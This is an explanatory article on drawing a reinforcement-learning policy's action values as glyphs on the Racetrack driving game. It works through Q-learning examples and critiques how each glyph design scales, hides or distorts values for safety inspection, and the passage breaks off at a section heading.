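# Visualising a reinforcement-learning policy's action values to judge its confidence and safety

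## What are action values, and why inspect them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and takes an *action*. The environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Some methods do this by estimating, for each action in each state, how much reward is still to come. These estimates are the *action values*, or Q-values.

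An engineer can still read out a policy's action values after training. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (Groß, Klauck and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that draws them as glyphs, small symbols whose shape and colour encode several numbers at once. The simplest of its three glyphs shows only the chosen action, and the most detailed shows every action value in a state. The tool is meant to help engineers judge whether a policy is safe enough to use, and its test case is a driving game called Racetrack.

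### Racetrack

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game and became a standard test problem in planning and reinforcement learning. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) gives its rules in full. (Gros, of Saarland University, and Groß, of TU Dresden, are different people who worked together on the glyph tool.) The map is a grid of free and wall cells, with a start line and a goal line. A state consists of the car's position (x, y) and velocity (vx, vy), all whole numbers. In each step the agent adds −1, 0 or 1 to each component of the velocity, which gives nine possible actions, including no acceleration. The car then travels in a straight line by its new velocity. It crashes if the line meets a wall or leaves the map, and it wins if the line touches the goal first.

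The road is wet, so with probability 0.1 the acceleration fails and the car keeps its old velocity. The agent therefore has to plan ahead. A car moving at four cells per step that brakes at every step still rolls 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells before it stops, or 10 cells if the first attempt to brake fails.

Racetrack is a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state, and a reward for each transition. The next state depends only on the present state and action. For this to hold, the state has to include velocity, because a crash may be unavoidable at speed 4 from a cell that is safe at speed 1.

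Gros and colleagues give a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash and 0 for every other step. These numbers are a design choice, and other papers use different ones. Groß and colleagues use rewards between −100 and 100, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives −20 for a crash. The choice changes what an action value means. If the goal reward is 100, an action that is equally likely to lead to the goal or a crash on the next step has a value of 25 when the crash reward is −50, 40 when it is −20, and 0 when it is −100.

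### From rewards to action values

Later rewards count for less, by an amount that depends on the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the second step's reward by γ, the third's by γ², and so on, and the sum of the rewards after discounting is the *return*. In Racetrack, reaching the goal on the tenth step adds 100 × γ⁹ to the return from the start, which is about 91 for γ = 0.99, 63 for γ = 0.95 and 2 for γ = 0.65. With these rewards, the discount is also the only thing that makes the return higher when the agent reaches the goal sooner. Gros and colleagues tried a small penalty for each step instead, but training converged very poorly.

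The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy these values satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, write in this form:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )

The sum is over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, R is the reward for that transition, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's value is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. If the run ends at s′, the future value is zero.

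A small case shows the equation at work, with the rewards of Gros and colleagues and γ = 0.99. A car stands at cell (0, 0) and moves one cell east per step. A wall fills the column x = 2, and the goal is the cell (1, 1). Suppose the agent leaves the velocity alone. The car arrives at (1, 0), still moving east, with the wall directly ahead. The best action there is to cancel the eastward motion and turn north. With probability 0.9 this carries the car into the goal, and with probability 0.1 it fails and the car hits the wall:

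0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50) = 85

One step earlier, leaving the velocity alone therefore has the value 0.99 × 85 = 84.15. The alternative is to accelerate north at once. With probability 0.9 the car moves diagonally into the goal. With probability 0.1 it ends up at (1, 0) as before, where the best action is worth 85:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.99 × 85 ≈ 98.4

Waiting one step lowers the value by about 14 points. On a dry road it would lower the value by only one point, from 100 to 99, so almost all of the difference comes from the risk of a crash one step later. Neither action can crash the car immediately, but their values differ because of what may happen next.

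### How a network learns the values

Q-learning starts with arbitrary estimates of these values and corrects them after each step the agent takes. If the action brought reward r and led to state s′, the method computes a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), and moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards it. With an old estimate of 60, no reward, a best next value of 85, γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 0.1, the target is 84.15 and the new estimate is about 62.4. Over many runs, the effects of goals and crashes spread back to the estimates for the states that lead to them.

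A table with one entry per state and action soon becomes too large. Deep Q-learning replaces it with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs one value per action. The network of Gros and colleagues has 15 inputs: position, velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the goal. These feed into two layers of 64 units, followed by nine outputs. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between output and target. To keep training stable, the algorithm computes the target from an older copy of the weights, so that it does not shift with every correction, and draws training examples at random from a store of past steps.

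To discover anything, the agent must also try actions that look bad. Gros and colleagues let it act at random with probability ε, which starts at 1 and shrinks after every run until it reaches 0.0001. With their settings, this takes about 9,200 runs out of a maximum of 100,000. From then on, the agent almost always follows the *greedy rule* of taking the action with the highest of the nine outputs.

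The greedy rule depends only on which of the nine outputs is highest. The car would drive the same way if every output rose by 10, or if the best action's lead shrank from 100 points to a hundredth of a point. Watching the car drive therefore doesn't show how good the best action is or how close the others came. The outputs estimate both, though the estimates may be wrong.

### Why a good score is not enough

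Before a policy controls something that matters, an engineer has to confirm that it behaves safely or find the particular weakness that further training should remove. Groß and colleagues call this certification. The obvious evidence, an average score over many runs and recordings of a few of them, covers only the states that the policy happens to reach.

Agents with the same perfect score in an easy setting can differ greatly in risk, as experiments by Gros and colleagues showed in 2020. They compared agents trained by deep Q-learning with agents trained to imitate an expert's optimal moves. From the start line on a dry road, every agent won every run. On the wet road, the deep Q-learning agents reached the goal more than 1.5 times as often as the strongest imitators. Gros and colleagues attribute this gap to the fastest routes, which pass very close to the walls and work only as long as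 each move is optimal.

Gros and colleagues also checked single decisions, in states that included random positions and speeds, and counted the fatal ones, after which a crash is unavoidable. The deep Q-learning agents made more fatal decisions than the neural networks that learned by plain imitation, though they crashed less often in complete runs. The researchers suppose that the agents avoid the states in which they would choose badly. If so, recordings of ordinary runs would rarely show those mistakes, but an unusual start or an unlucky skid could lead to them.

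Even in this small game, a single run leaves most states unvisited. Maze, one of the maps that Groß and colleagues use, has 606 free cells. With velocities from −5 to 5 in each direction, that gives 73,326 states. A run of thirty steps visits at most 31 of them.

Automatic checks can assess a policy only in part. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, which runs the policy many times in a formal model of the task and estimates how often a property holds, such as reaching the goal, along with the estimate's likely error. The method treats the network as a black box, but it needs an executable formal model and works from individual start states. Gros and colleagues (2025) report a map on which standard deep Q-learning reached the goal with a probability of only 0.5. That is low enough to reject the policy,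 but it does not show which decision went wrong. Groß and colleagues present visual inspection as a companion to such checks.

An arrow for the chosen action in every state would show the engineer some outright mistakes, such as a car steering into a wall. It would miss others because, as Groß and colleagues point out, the values of the remaining actions may be equally high or low. In two constructed states on a dry road, with the same rewards and discount factor as before, the greedy action is to accelerate north, which leads to the goal in five steps and so has a value of 100 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 96.1. The first state is on open road, where any other acceleration adds at most two steps, so the eight alternatives have values between 94.1 and 96.1. The second is at a tight corner, where all eight alternatives send the car straight into a wall and have a value of −50.

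The arrows are identical, but a wrong choice would waste a step or two on the open road and end the run at the corner. If only the next step is slippery, the value on the open road hardly changes, since a failed acceleration only delays the car. At the corner, a failed acceleration causes a crash, so the value of the greedy action drops to 0.9 × 96.1 + 0.1 × (−50) ≈ 81.5. An engineer who sees all nine values would know to look at the corner first.

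### Action values and saliency maps

Displays of this kind belong to explainable reinforcement learning, which studies how to make agents' behaviour understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and how they explain it. Visual analysis is the smallest of the four groups that explain whole policies, with ten works. The glyph tool is not one of them, although it would fit there.

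Saliency maps are far more common, with 32 works in the survey using them to explain single actions. When the state is an image, a saliency map lays a heat map over it to mark the pixels that mattered most for the agent's choice. One way to compute it is to blur a small patch, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the image. In Saulières's example from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the agent moves right and the map highlights the player's figure and the pills along its path.

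Such a map concerns the network's input. It can reveal that an agent relies on something irrelevant, such as a score counter in the corner of the screen, but it does not show whether moving left would have been nearly as good or would have ended the game. Action values estimate this, but they do not show which inputs produced them. For example, a row of nine low values at a Racetrack corner is a warning, but it does not show which of the network's 15 inputs made them low.

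The two approaches can both use action values, since some saliency methods score a pixel by how much the action values change when they disturb it. PolicyExplainer, a tool by Mishra and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It displays the expected future reward of states and also answers questions such as "Why not take this other action?" by naming the state features behind the choice. These answers require features that a person can understand, so Mishra and colleagues left out tasks in which the state is a raw image.

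In Saulières' survey, a single glyph comes closest to the category "expected outcomes", which covers explanations that justify an action by its likely results. Most of the works there that explain an action through its reward split the value into parts, one for each kind of reward, so that a person can see what the agent stands to gain or lose. The Racetrack networks output only one number per action, which already combines the chance of reaching the goal with the risk of a crash.

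## How can the action values of one state be drawn, and what does each drawing lose?

A Racetrack state has nine action values, which have to be drawn inside one grid cell. The tool of Groß and colleagues offers three glyphs for this: Chosen Action shows only the greedy action, Directional Aggregation combines the values into a single direction, and the Q-Glyph shows all nine. Teaching material often splits the cell into coloured triangles instead.

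The drawings all show the same example state so that readers can compare them. Its action values are hypothetical, but Groß and colleagues found values as low as −1500 in their networks.

| | West | No change east–west | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | NW: −60 | N: 20 | NE: 85 |
| No change north–south | W: −1500 | No acceleration: 70 | E: 90 |
| South | SW: −80 | S: 10 | SE: 80 |

The greedy action is to accelerate east. Northeast and southeast are nearly as good, keeping the present velocity is somewhat worse, and every action with a westward component has a negative value.

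### Scaling the values

Before it draws either of the two more detailed glyphs, the tool converts each action value q into a number ω between −1 and 1. The user can choose between two formulas:

- Clamped range: ω = q / 100, with results below −1 set to −1 and results above 1 set to 1
- Full range: ω = q / qmax, where qmax is the largest absolute action value in the policy or policy ensemble under inspection

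The rewards in this version of Racetrack lie between −100 and 100, so the true action values do too. But in the policies that Groß and colleagues analysed, the network's estimates ranged from below −1500 to slightly above 100. After consulting domain experts, they clamped the values to the reward range and kept the full range as an option.

With clamping, the example state has the scaled values 0.9 for east, 0.85 for northeast, 0.7 for no acceleration and −1 for west. If −1500 is the most extreme value in the ensemble, full-range scaling also gives −1 for west but shrinks east to 0.06, northeast to 0.057 and no acceleration to 0.047.

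Clamping gives every value of −100 or less the same scaled value, −1. An estimate of −100 can be correct, since an action that crashes the car at once has that value. No action can have a true value of −150 or −1500, but estimates that low look the same as −100, so the viewer cannot see that the network is wrong or by how much. Clamping can also hide which action is best. If east had the value −120 and the other eight actions −1500, all nine scaled values would be −1.

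Full-range scaling preserves the order and proportions of the values, but an outlier compresses the rest into a small part of the scale. With qmax at 1500, all legitimate values lie between −0.067 and 0.067, one fifteenth of the scale. The 170-point gap between east and southwest, one of the best actions in the example and one of the worst, shrinks from 1.7 on the clamped scale to 0.11. Because qmax comes from the whole policy or ensemble, a single extreme output also flattens the glyphs of every other state, and one badly trained policy can flatten the glyphs of all the others in an ensemble.

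The scaling follows the windowing technique that Lie, Kehrer and Hauser describe in *Critical Design and Realization Aspects of Glyph-based 3D Data Visualization*. The user picks a lower and an upper limit. Values between them are scaled linearly to the output range, values below get the minimum, and values above get the maximum. Radiologists call this contrast enhancement. The glyph tool leaves out the paper's next step, which raises the scaled value to a power that the user can adjust, making differences in one part of the range easier to see.

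Such a step could ease the trade-off between clamping and using the full range. Suppose the tool took the square root of each full-range value's magnitude and then restored its sign. East would rise from 0.06 to 0.24, an estimate of −150 would become −0.32, and −1500 would stay at −1. Both the outlier and the ordinary values would be visible, but equal distances on the scale would no longer represent equal differences in value.

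### The Chosen Action glyph

Groß and colleagues set three design goals for their glyphs. A glyph should be compact but have enough area to show its colour. Its shape should convey direction, so that viewers don't have to look it up in a legend. It should also be flat, because the tool stacks the glyphs of several policies on top of one another.

Arrows meet these goals poorly, although they are the obvious symbol for an acceleration. Making an arrow thicker makes its colour easier to see but its direction harder to read. Zooming out makes the glyphs so small that the viewer has to rely mostly on colour. An arrow also cannot represent the choice not to accelerate.

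The tool therefore draws a raindrop, a flattened cone with a wide round base and a narrow round tip. The tip points in the direction of the greedy action. If that action is not to accelerate, the tip points straight up from the map, so the raindrop looks like a circle from above.

Colour also shows the direction. Each angle has its own colour on a scale named romaO, and black means no acceleration. The scale is cyclic, so it ends with the colour it began with, just as a full turn ends in the direction where it started. It is one of a family of colour maps by the geoscientist Fabio Crameri. In *The misuse of colour in science communication*, Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020) explain that such maps are perceptually uniform, meaning that equal steps in the data look like equal steps in colour. The common rainbow scale exaggerates some differences and hides others, and the resulting visual error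 can exceed 7% of the displayed range. On a map of directions, this distortion could make one change of course look like a sharp boundary and another of the same size almost disappear.

In the example state, the Chosen Action glyph is a drop that points east. It would look the same whether northeast had a value of 89.9 or −1500. The glyph has only nine possible forms, one per action, and is the same whether the values are clamped or shown over their full range.

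### The Directional Aggregation glyph

The Directional Aggregation glyph has the same drop shape, but all the scaled values influence where it points. Groß and colleagues want it to show at a glance how "certain" the policy's decision is. They treat each action value as the policy's confidence in that action and compute a weighted sum of the accelerations:

d = (1/9) · Σ ωᵢ · aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the acceleration of action i as a pair of numbers, such as (1, 0) for east, (1, 1) for northeast and (−1, 0) for west. The sum covers all nine actions. (The printed formula starts at i = 0, apparently by mistake, since the paper numbers the actions from 1 to 9.) A negative value reverses its action's direction, so a westward action with a negative value pushes the sum east.

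For the example state with clamping, the eastward component adds up the contributions of E, NE, SE, NW, W and SW:

(0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 1 + 0.8) / 9 = 0.55

The northward component adds up those of NE, N, NW, SW, S and SE:

(0.85 + 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.8) / 9 ≈ 0.04

The result, d ≈ (0.55, 0.04), points about 4 degrees north of east, so here the drop agrees with the greedy action.

The drop is a large circle with radius r₀ and a small circle with radius r₁, joined by straight sides. The tool sets the distance between their centres to the length of d plus r₀ − r₁, so the tip sticks out beyond the large circle by exactly the length of d. Without the added r₀ − r₁, the small circle would disappear inside the large one when d is short. The drop takes its colour from the same cyclic scale as before, and if d is exactly zero, the tool draws a black circle.

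Full-range scaling gives d ≈ (0.14, 0.003) for the same state. The drop still points east, but it sticks out a quarter as far. Its length now depends mostly on the estimate for west, which cannot be right and supplies 79% of the eastward component, compared with 20% under clamping.

### What the sum discards

The losses described in this part are deductions from the published formula, not findings that Groß and colleagues report. The formula turns nine numbers into two, so very different states can produce the same drop. Which states do so becomes clear after grouping the opposite actions, whose accelerations differ only in sign:

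9d = (ω_E − ω_W) · (1, 0) + (ω_N − ω_S) · (0, 1) + (ω_NE − ω_SW) · (1, 1) + (ω_NW − ω_SE) · (−1, 1)

The drop depends only on these four differences between opposite actions. The value of not accelerating has no effect on it, because that action's acceleration is (0, 0). If that value rose from 70 to 95 in the example state, not accelerating would become the greedy action. The Chosen Action glyph would change from an east-pointing drop to a black circle, but the Directional Aggregation glyph would still point east with the same length.

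Adding the same amount to every value also leaves the drawing unchanged, as long as no value is clamped. A state where all nine actions have the value 90 and a state where all nine have −90 both produce a black circle. The choice of action makes no difference in either state, but the first is close to the best possible outcome, while in the second a crash is almost certain.

Two good actions can also cancel each other out. If east and west both have a value of 90 and all other actions have −50, the glyph is again a black circle. A wrong choice in that state would be disastrous, but the glyph is the same as for a state where every choice is equally good.

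The drop can also look the same when one action is good as when the opposite action is bad. For example, d is (0.11, 0) both when east has the value 100 and every other action has 0, and when west has the value −100 and every other action has 0. In the second case, the drop points east even though accelerating east is no better than accelerating north or south.

Diagonal actions influence the sum more than other actions do. The vector (1, 1) is longer than (1, 0) by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41, so a northeast value of 71 adds a vector about as long as an east value of 100 does. This makes sense if the sum represents an average acceleration, because a diagonal action changes the velocity by more, but less sense if it represents certainty, because the policy does not favour an action for being diagonal.

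The drop can also point away from the greedy action. Suppose that east has the value 90, that north, northwest and west have 80, and that all other values are 0. The policy accelerates east. The three slightly lower values together outweigh it:

d = (0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8, 0.8 + 0.8) / 9 ≈ (−0.08, 0.18)

This drop points slightly west of north, 114 degrees away from the policy's choice. It correctly shows that most of the good options lie to the northwest, but an engineer who mistook it for the next move would expect the car to turn the wrong way.

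Averaging two good directions can produce a bad one. For example, a car with an obstacle to its northeast might be able to pass it on either side, with a value of 90 for both north and east, −50 for northeast and 0 for everything else. The average is then (0.4, 0.4) / 9 ≈ (0.04, 0.04), so the drop points northeast, at the obstacle. Only a northeast value below −90 would make the drop point the other way.

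These cases also limit what the drop's length can show. The length can reach at most about 0.70, and only when the actions on one side have the value 1 and those opposite have −1. If no value is negative, the length cannot exceed 0.35. If one action has the value 100 and the other eight have 0, the best action is very clear, yet the length is only 0.11 when that action points north, south, east or west. A long drop therefore means that the good actions lie on one side and the bad actions on the other. The example state has this pattern, and its drop has a length of 0.55, which is close to the maximum.

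A neural network's outputs rarely cancel exactly, so a state with almost equal values will usually produce a nearly round drop in a full colour, and that colour may reflect a tiny difference. If the tool applies the formula literally, black will mostly appear when clamping has made all the values equal. This happens, for instance, when every estimate is −100 or lower, so a black circle could mark a state in which the network predicts a crash whatever the car does.

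The aggregated drop still distinguishes the open road from the tight corner in the previous section, which have the same Chosen Action glyph. Its length is less than 0.01 on the open road and 0.16 at the corner. The formula separates these two states well because each has a single greedy action and roughly equal alternatives.

### One triangle per action

The usual way to show several action values in a cell comes from simpler grid worlds, where an agent moves one cell at a time to the north, south, east or west. DeNero and Klein's *graphicsGridworldDisplay.py*, part of UC Berkeley's teaching projects on artificial intelligence, is a widely copied version. The program draws both diagonals of the square cell and gives each of the four triangles to the action that points towards it. Positive values are green, negative values are red, and zero is black.

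The program also prints each value in its triangle to two decimal places, in white for the best action and in grey for the others. These numbers are more precise than any of the three glyphs, but a viewer too far away to read them sees only the colours.

DeNero and Klein scale the two colours separately, using the brightest green for the highest value in the grid and the brightest red for the lowest. If those extremes are 90 and −1500, the east and west triangles of the example state are equally intense, although one value is almost 17 times the other in magnitude. North is about a fifth as intense as east, and south about a ninth. The outlier does not affect the colours of the positive values, as it would with full-range scaling. It still compresses the colour range of the other negative values, so −80 elsewhere in the grid would be almost black.

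Other programs use a single colour scale for all values. cartabinaria's Python notebook *Qlearning on the Grid World* splits the cell in the same way but spreads the colours between the lowest and highest values in the table. With extremes of −1500 and 90, south, north and east would all fall in the top 5% of the scale. The colour for zero would also depend on the data, so a viewer could not tell from the colours alone which actions have negative values.

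In Racetrack, four triangles can show the values for north, east, south and west, but not for the four diagonal actions or the no-acceleration action. In the example state, this leaves out the second-, third- and fourth-best actions, so east would seem to lead by 70 points when northeast is only 5 points behind.

According to Crameri and colleagues, about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency, and many of them cannot read a scale that pairs red with a green of similar lightness. The printed minus signs help these viewers only when the numbers are large enough to read.

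### The Q-Glyph

The Q-Glyph can show all nine actions. It is a variant of the *star glyph*, a small graphic with one axis per variable, arranged like the spokes of a wheel (Fuchs, Isenberg and colleagues, 2014, *The Influence of Contour on Similarity Perception of Star Glyphs*). The length of the line along each axis shows that variable's value. Some versions connect the ends of the lines to form a closed outline.

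In most star glyphs, the direction of an axis has no meaning, so the designer can arrange the variables in any order. In Racetrack, eight of the nine actions are directions, so a spoke pointing northeast can stand for accelerating northeast. The ninth action, no acceleration, has no direction and so no spoke, and an ordinary star glyph has no place for a value at its centre. Groß and colleagues solve this by dividing the glyph into a central disc for no acceleration and a surrounding rim for the other eight actions.

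In both parts, a circle halfway between the inner and outer edges marks the value zero. The geometry works as follows:

- In the rim, each action has a triangular spike whose base lies on the zero circle. If ω is positive, the tip points outward and reaches the outer edge of the rim at ω = 1. If ω is negative, the tip points inward and reaches the inner edge at ω = −1.
- In the centre, a ring starts at the zero circle. It grows outward for positive values and inward for negative ones. At ω = −1 it fills the whole inner half of the disc.

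The tool computes the spikes in polar coordinates, by angle and distance from the centre, which stops them from crossing the zero circle and gives them slightly curved sides. The zero circle in the rim has a visible thickness, so an action with value zero does not vanish. Optional black lines mark the edges of the centre and the rim, so a viewer can judge how close a spike comes to its limit.

Colour shows the same information as shape. The tool uses vik, one of Crameri's diverging colour scales, which gives positive and negative values different colours on either side of a neutral middle. Crameri and colleagues recommend diverging scales for data centred on a meaningful value such as zero. A transparent grid pattern marks the greedy action, because the colours and lengths of the best few actions are often too similar to tell apart.

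With clamping, the example state becomes a lopsided star. Three long spikes point outward to the northeast, east and southeast, and the east one has the grid pattern. Short spikes point outward to the north and south. On the west side, three spikes point inward, and the middle one reaches the edge of the central disc. The ring in the centre extends 70% of the way from its zero circle to the edge of the disc. A viewer can see that eastward actions are good, not accelerating is acceptable and westward actions are bad. The drawing does not show that the value for west is −1500 rather than −100.

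In the full-range version, the inward spike for west is just as long, and the spike for east covers only 6% of its available length. The outlier is obvious, but the differences among the eight other actions are practically invisible.

### How precisely can a viewer read it?

*Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2023), a paper on choosing between glyph designs, points out that small glyphs convey values with relatively low precision. Suppose a Q-Glyph is 200 pixels wide and its central disc takes up half of its radius. The rim is then 50 pixels wide, with 25 pixels between the zero circle and the outer edge. With clamping, the spike for east in the example state is only 1.25 pixels longer than the spike for northeast. In a glyph 40 pixels wide, the difference is a quarter of a pixel. Without the grid pattern, few viewers could tell which action the policy will take.

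The geometry also makes positive values look larger than negative ones. In the central disc, the ring for ω = 1 covers three times the area of the ring for ω = −1, because it lies further out. At 0.7 and −0.7 the ratio is about two to one. The effect is smaller in the rim, where a full outward spike covers 25% more area than a full inward one, with the same proportions as before. Lie and colleagues warn that changing a glyph's shape often changes its area too, and they advise designers to compensate. The published formulas for the Q-Glyph contain no such correction. A strong warning therefore covers less area than an equally strong endorsement, which is the wrong way round for a display meant to reveal danger.

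In experiments, people compared ordinary star glyphs less accurately when the glyphs showed more values. Fuchs and colleagues showed 24 people, half of them visualisation experts, a star glyph surrounded by eight others and asked them to pick the one with the closest data values. With three values per glyph, 76.7% of answers were correct. With ten, 40.6% were correct, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. In about 16% of cases, people chose a smaller copy of the same shape, which suggests they were comparing outlines rather than values.

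The experts read the glyph more accurately without an outline. With ten values, they answered correctly in 66.7% of cases when the glyph consisted of separate lines, 41.7% when an outline connected the ends of the lines, and 25% when only the outline was visible. This evidence favours the design of the Q-Glyph, which has nine values and no outline connecting its tips. In a later experiment, tick marks and grid lines improved people's accuracy only for glyphs with outlines, so the Q-Glyph's guide lines may help less than one might expect. However, the star glyphs in these experiments had no negative values, for which a zero line would matter.

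The order of the axes can also affect how people read a star glyph. In *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes*, Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked 15 students to sort star glyphs with eight axes into groups. Half of the trials placed similar variables next to each other, which produced smooth shapes, and the rest placed dissimilar variables next to each other, which produced spiky ones. The students grouped the spiky shapes slightly better, with a median score of 0.69 compared with 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was largest when two of the eight variables were noise (0.58 compared with 0.52), and it disappeared when none were.

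A spikier order would break the Q-Glyph's link between a spike's position and its action's direction. Neighbouring actions, such as east and northeast, lead to similar velocities and will often have similar values, so the Q-Glyph's order is probably closer to the smooth arrangement. Miller and colleagues found no clear difference between spiky and smooth orders when all the spikes are relevant to the decision, as all eight are here. The fixed order therefore seems to be only a small disadvantage for the viewer.

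Single spikes deserve more caution. Klippel, Hardisty and colleagues report in *Colour-enhanced star plot glyphs* that conspicuous features, such as a lone spike, influence how people classify star glyphs. This can be useful in Racetrack, where a lone outward spike marks a state with only one good action. But under full-range scaling, the example state's most conspicuous feature is the spike for west, which draws attention to an error in the network's estimate and away from the choice between east and its neighbours.

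### Spikes that point inward

In the Q-Glyph, the position of a spike shows which action it stands for, and the direction of its tip shows whether the action's value is positive or negative. When the value for east is positive, its spike lies on the east side and points east, but position and direction conflict when a value is negative. In the example state, the spike for west lies on the west side but points east.

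Groß and colleagues are aware of this. They explain that an inward spike shows that the policy strongly suggests avoiding the action and choosing an opposing one, and that the spike's position is enough to identify the action. This explanation works in the example state because west is the worst action and east is the best.

This drawing fails in a narrow east-west corridor. Accelerating north or south would crash the car into a wall, so both actions have the value −100. The spike for north points south and the spike for south points north, so a viewer who followed either one would steer the car into a wall. An inward spike looks like an arrow towards the opposite action, but one action's low value gives no information about the opposite action's value.

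Indirect evidence suggests that viewers pay attention to where spikes point. When Miller and colleagues asked participants how they had compared the glyphs, most said they had focused mainly on the orientation of the spikes. Those glyphs had no inward spikes, and participants sorted them rather than using them to choose an action, so the study does not show how often people would misread a Q-Glyph. Groß and colleagues asked users how easy the Q-Glyph was to understand, but none of their rating questions dealt specifically with inward spikes.

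The colours help somewhat, since inward spikes always have a colour from the negative half of the scale. An ordinary star glyph would avoid the conflict by placing −1 at the centre and 1 at the outer edge, so that every spike pointed outward. But the worst actions would then have no visible spike, and the viewer would have to estimate from length alone where positive values begin.

### The four drawings compared

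The table compares the drawings for the example state, assuming clamping for the Q-Glyph and the Directional Aggregation glyph, and DeNero and Klein's separate red and green scales for the triangles. The losses listed come from the calculations above.

| Drawing | The example state | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen Action glyph | Drop pointing east | The greedy action, including no acceleration | All values, and how close the other actions come |
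| Directional Aggregation glyph | Long drop pointing 4° north of east | The side on which the better actions lie, and how strongly they differ from their opposites | The value of no acceleration, the overall level of the values, opposite actions that cancel, and sometimes the greedy action |
| Cell triangles | Bright green east, bright red west, dark green north and south | Exact printed values for four actions | The diagonal actions and no acceleration; from a distance, the relative size of positive and negative values |
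| Q-Glyph | Three long outward spikes in the east, three inward spikes in the west, wide central ring | All nine values between −100 and 100, their signs and the greedy action | Differences beyond ±100, and small differences when the glyph is small |

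## How are thousands of states and several policies shown on one map?

A glyph shows the action values of one state, but an engineer judging a policy needs to see many. The Maze map has 73,326 states, each with two coordinates for position and two for velocity. The network's other 11 inputs, the distances to walls and goals, follow from the position, so the display can omit them. Groß and colleagues fit the four coordinates onto a flat map by using its horizontal and vertical directions twice. Each cell on the track represents a position of the car, and the place inside the cell represents its velocity.

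### Position and velocity in one cell

The user first picks the velocities to display from a velocity selector, a small grid of boxes in the top right corner of the screen. The centre box represents a car at rest, and each of the other boxes represents a velocity in that box's direction from the centre. When the user rotates the track, the selector rotates with it, so its directions still match those on the map.

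Each cell holds one glyph when the user selects a single velocity. If the user selects several, the tool shrinks the glyphs and arranges them inside the cell in the same layout as the selector. For example, when the user selects the nine velocities from −1 to 1, the glyph in the middle of each cell shows what the policy does with a car at rest there, and the glyph at the eastern edge shows what it does with a car moving east at speed 1.

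The glyph's position in the cell shows the car's current velocity, while the direction of a drop's tip shows the car's acceleration. A drop at the eastern edge that points west therefore means that a car moving east will brake. A good policy should brake this way in front of a wall to the east, at least at higher speeds.

The more velocities a cell holds, the smaller its glyphs become. In a cell 40 pixels wide, each glyph is about 13 pixels wide with nine velocities, and less than 4 with all 121 velocities from −5 to 5. Making each of the 121 glyphs 40 pixels wide would require 440-pixel cells, and only eight of those fit on a Full HD screen. Users can't read every state in full detail at once, so they have to choose which ones to examine.

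### From the overview to a single run

Users usually start by viewing the Chosen Action glyphs for the whole track at one or a few velocities. Patches of one colour mark areas where the policy accelerates in the same direction. Users then select an area that looks suspicious or is known to be difficult, such as a sharp corner or narrow passage, and switch to Q-Glyphs to see all nine action values.

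Clicking a glyph starts a trace, a complete run of the policy from that state. The tool draws the car's successive positions as spheres joined by tubes, with Q-Glyphs above them. For the step the user selects, it adds one arrow for velocity and another for acceleration. Most earlier tools for inspecting policies began with individual runs. Starting from the map instead lets an engineer examine states that the policy rarely reaches by itself, where Gros and colleagues suspected that some of the fatal decisions lie.

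The computation is fast. Groß and colleagues timed ten policies on a desktop computer with an eight-core processor. Evaluating all 606 free cells of Maze took 29 milliseconds for one velocity, 663 for 25 velocities and 3,228 for all 121. The largest test covered about 73,000 states, which they report as 733,000 because the tool evaluates each state once per policy. Drawing the result took at most 5 milliseconds per frame, so the user can move around the map smoothly.

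The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, which each new variable multiplies. One more variable with ten possible values would raise the time from 3.2 seconds to about half a minute, and two would raise it to more than five minutes. The display would become a problem before the time did, because the map has no third pair of directions for showing more variables.

### Heat maps, action regions and slices

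Simpler state maps give each state a single colour. A heat map of the highest action value shows where the policy's prospects are good or poor, but not which action it will take or how much a mistake would lower the value. The open-road state and the tight-corner state from the first section would have the same colour because both have a highest value of 96.1, although a wrong choice loses at most 2 points on the open road and up to 146 in the tight corner.

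A map coloured by greedy action shows what the policy will do everywhere, and the borders between colours show where its choice changes, but the map gives no values. The Chosen Action glyphs turn into this kind of map when the user zooms out.

If a state has more than two variables, either kind of map can show only a *slice*, in which two variables vary and the others are fixed. A Racetrack map at a single velocity is a slice. Li and Xiang (2023), in *Vanishing Bias Heuristic-guided Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used slices to inspect a network that lands a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. The state has eight variables: position, speed, tilt, rate of rotation and whether each leg touches the ground. For each of the four actions, they plotted the action value as a surface over the horizontal and vertical position, with the other six variables set to zero.

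The surfaces peak near the landing pad, but this does not establish Li and Xiang's conclusion that the network learned correct values. Every point represents an upright, motionless lander in the air, and a lander falling fast through a position with a good value at rest may be about to crash. At the peak, the lander is positioned on the pad, but its legs do not touch the ground. Almost half of the points are below the height of the pad. The network returns a value even for combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, and the plot does not mark them.

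### What a map at zero velocity hides

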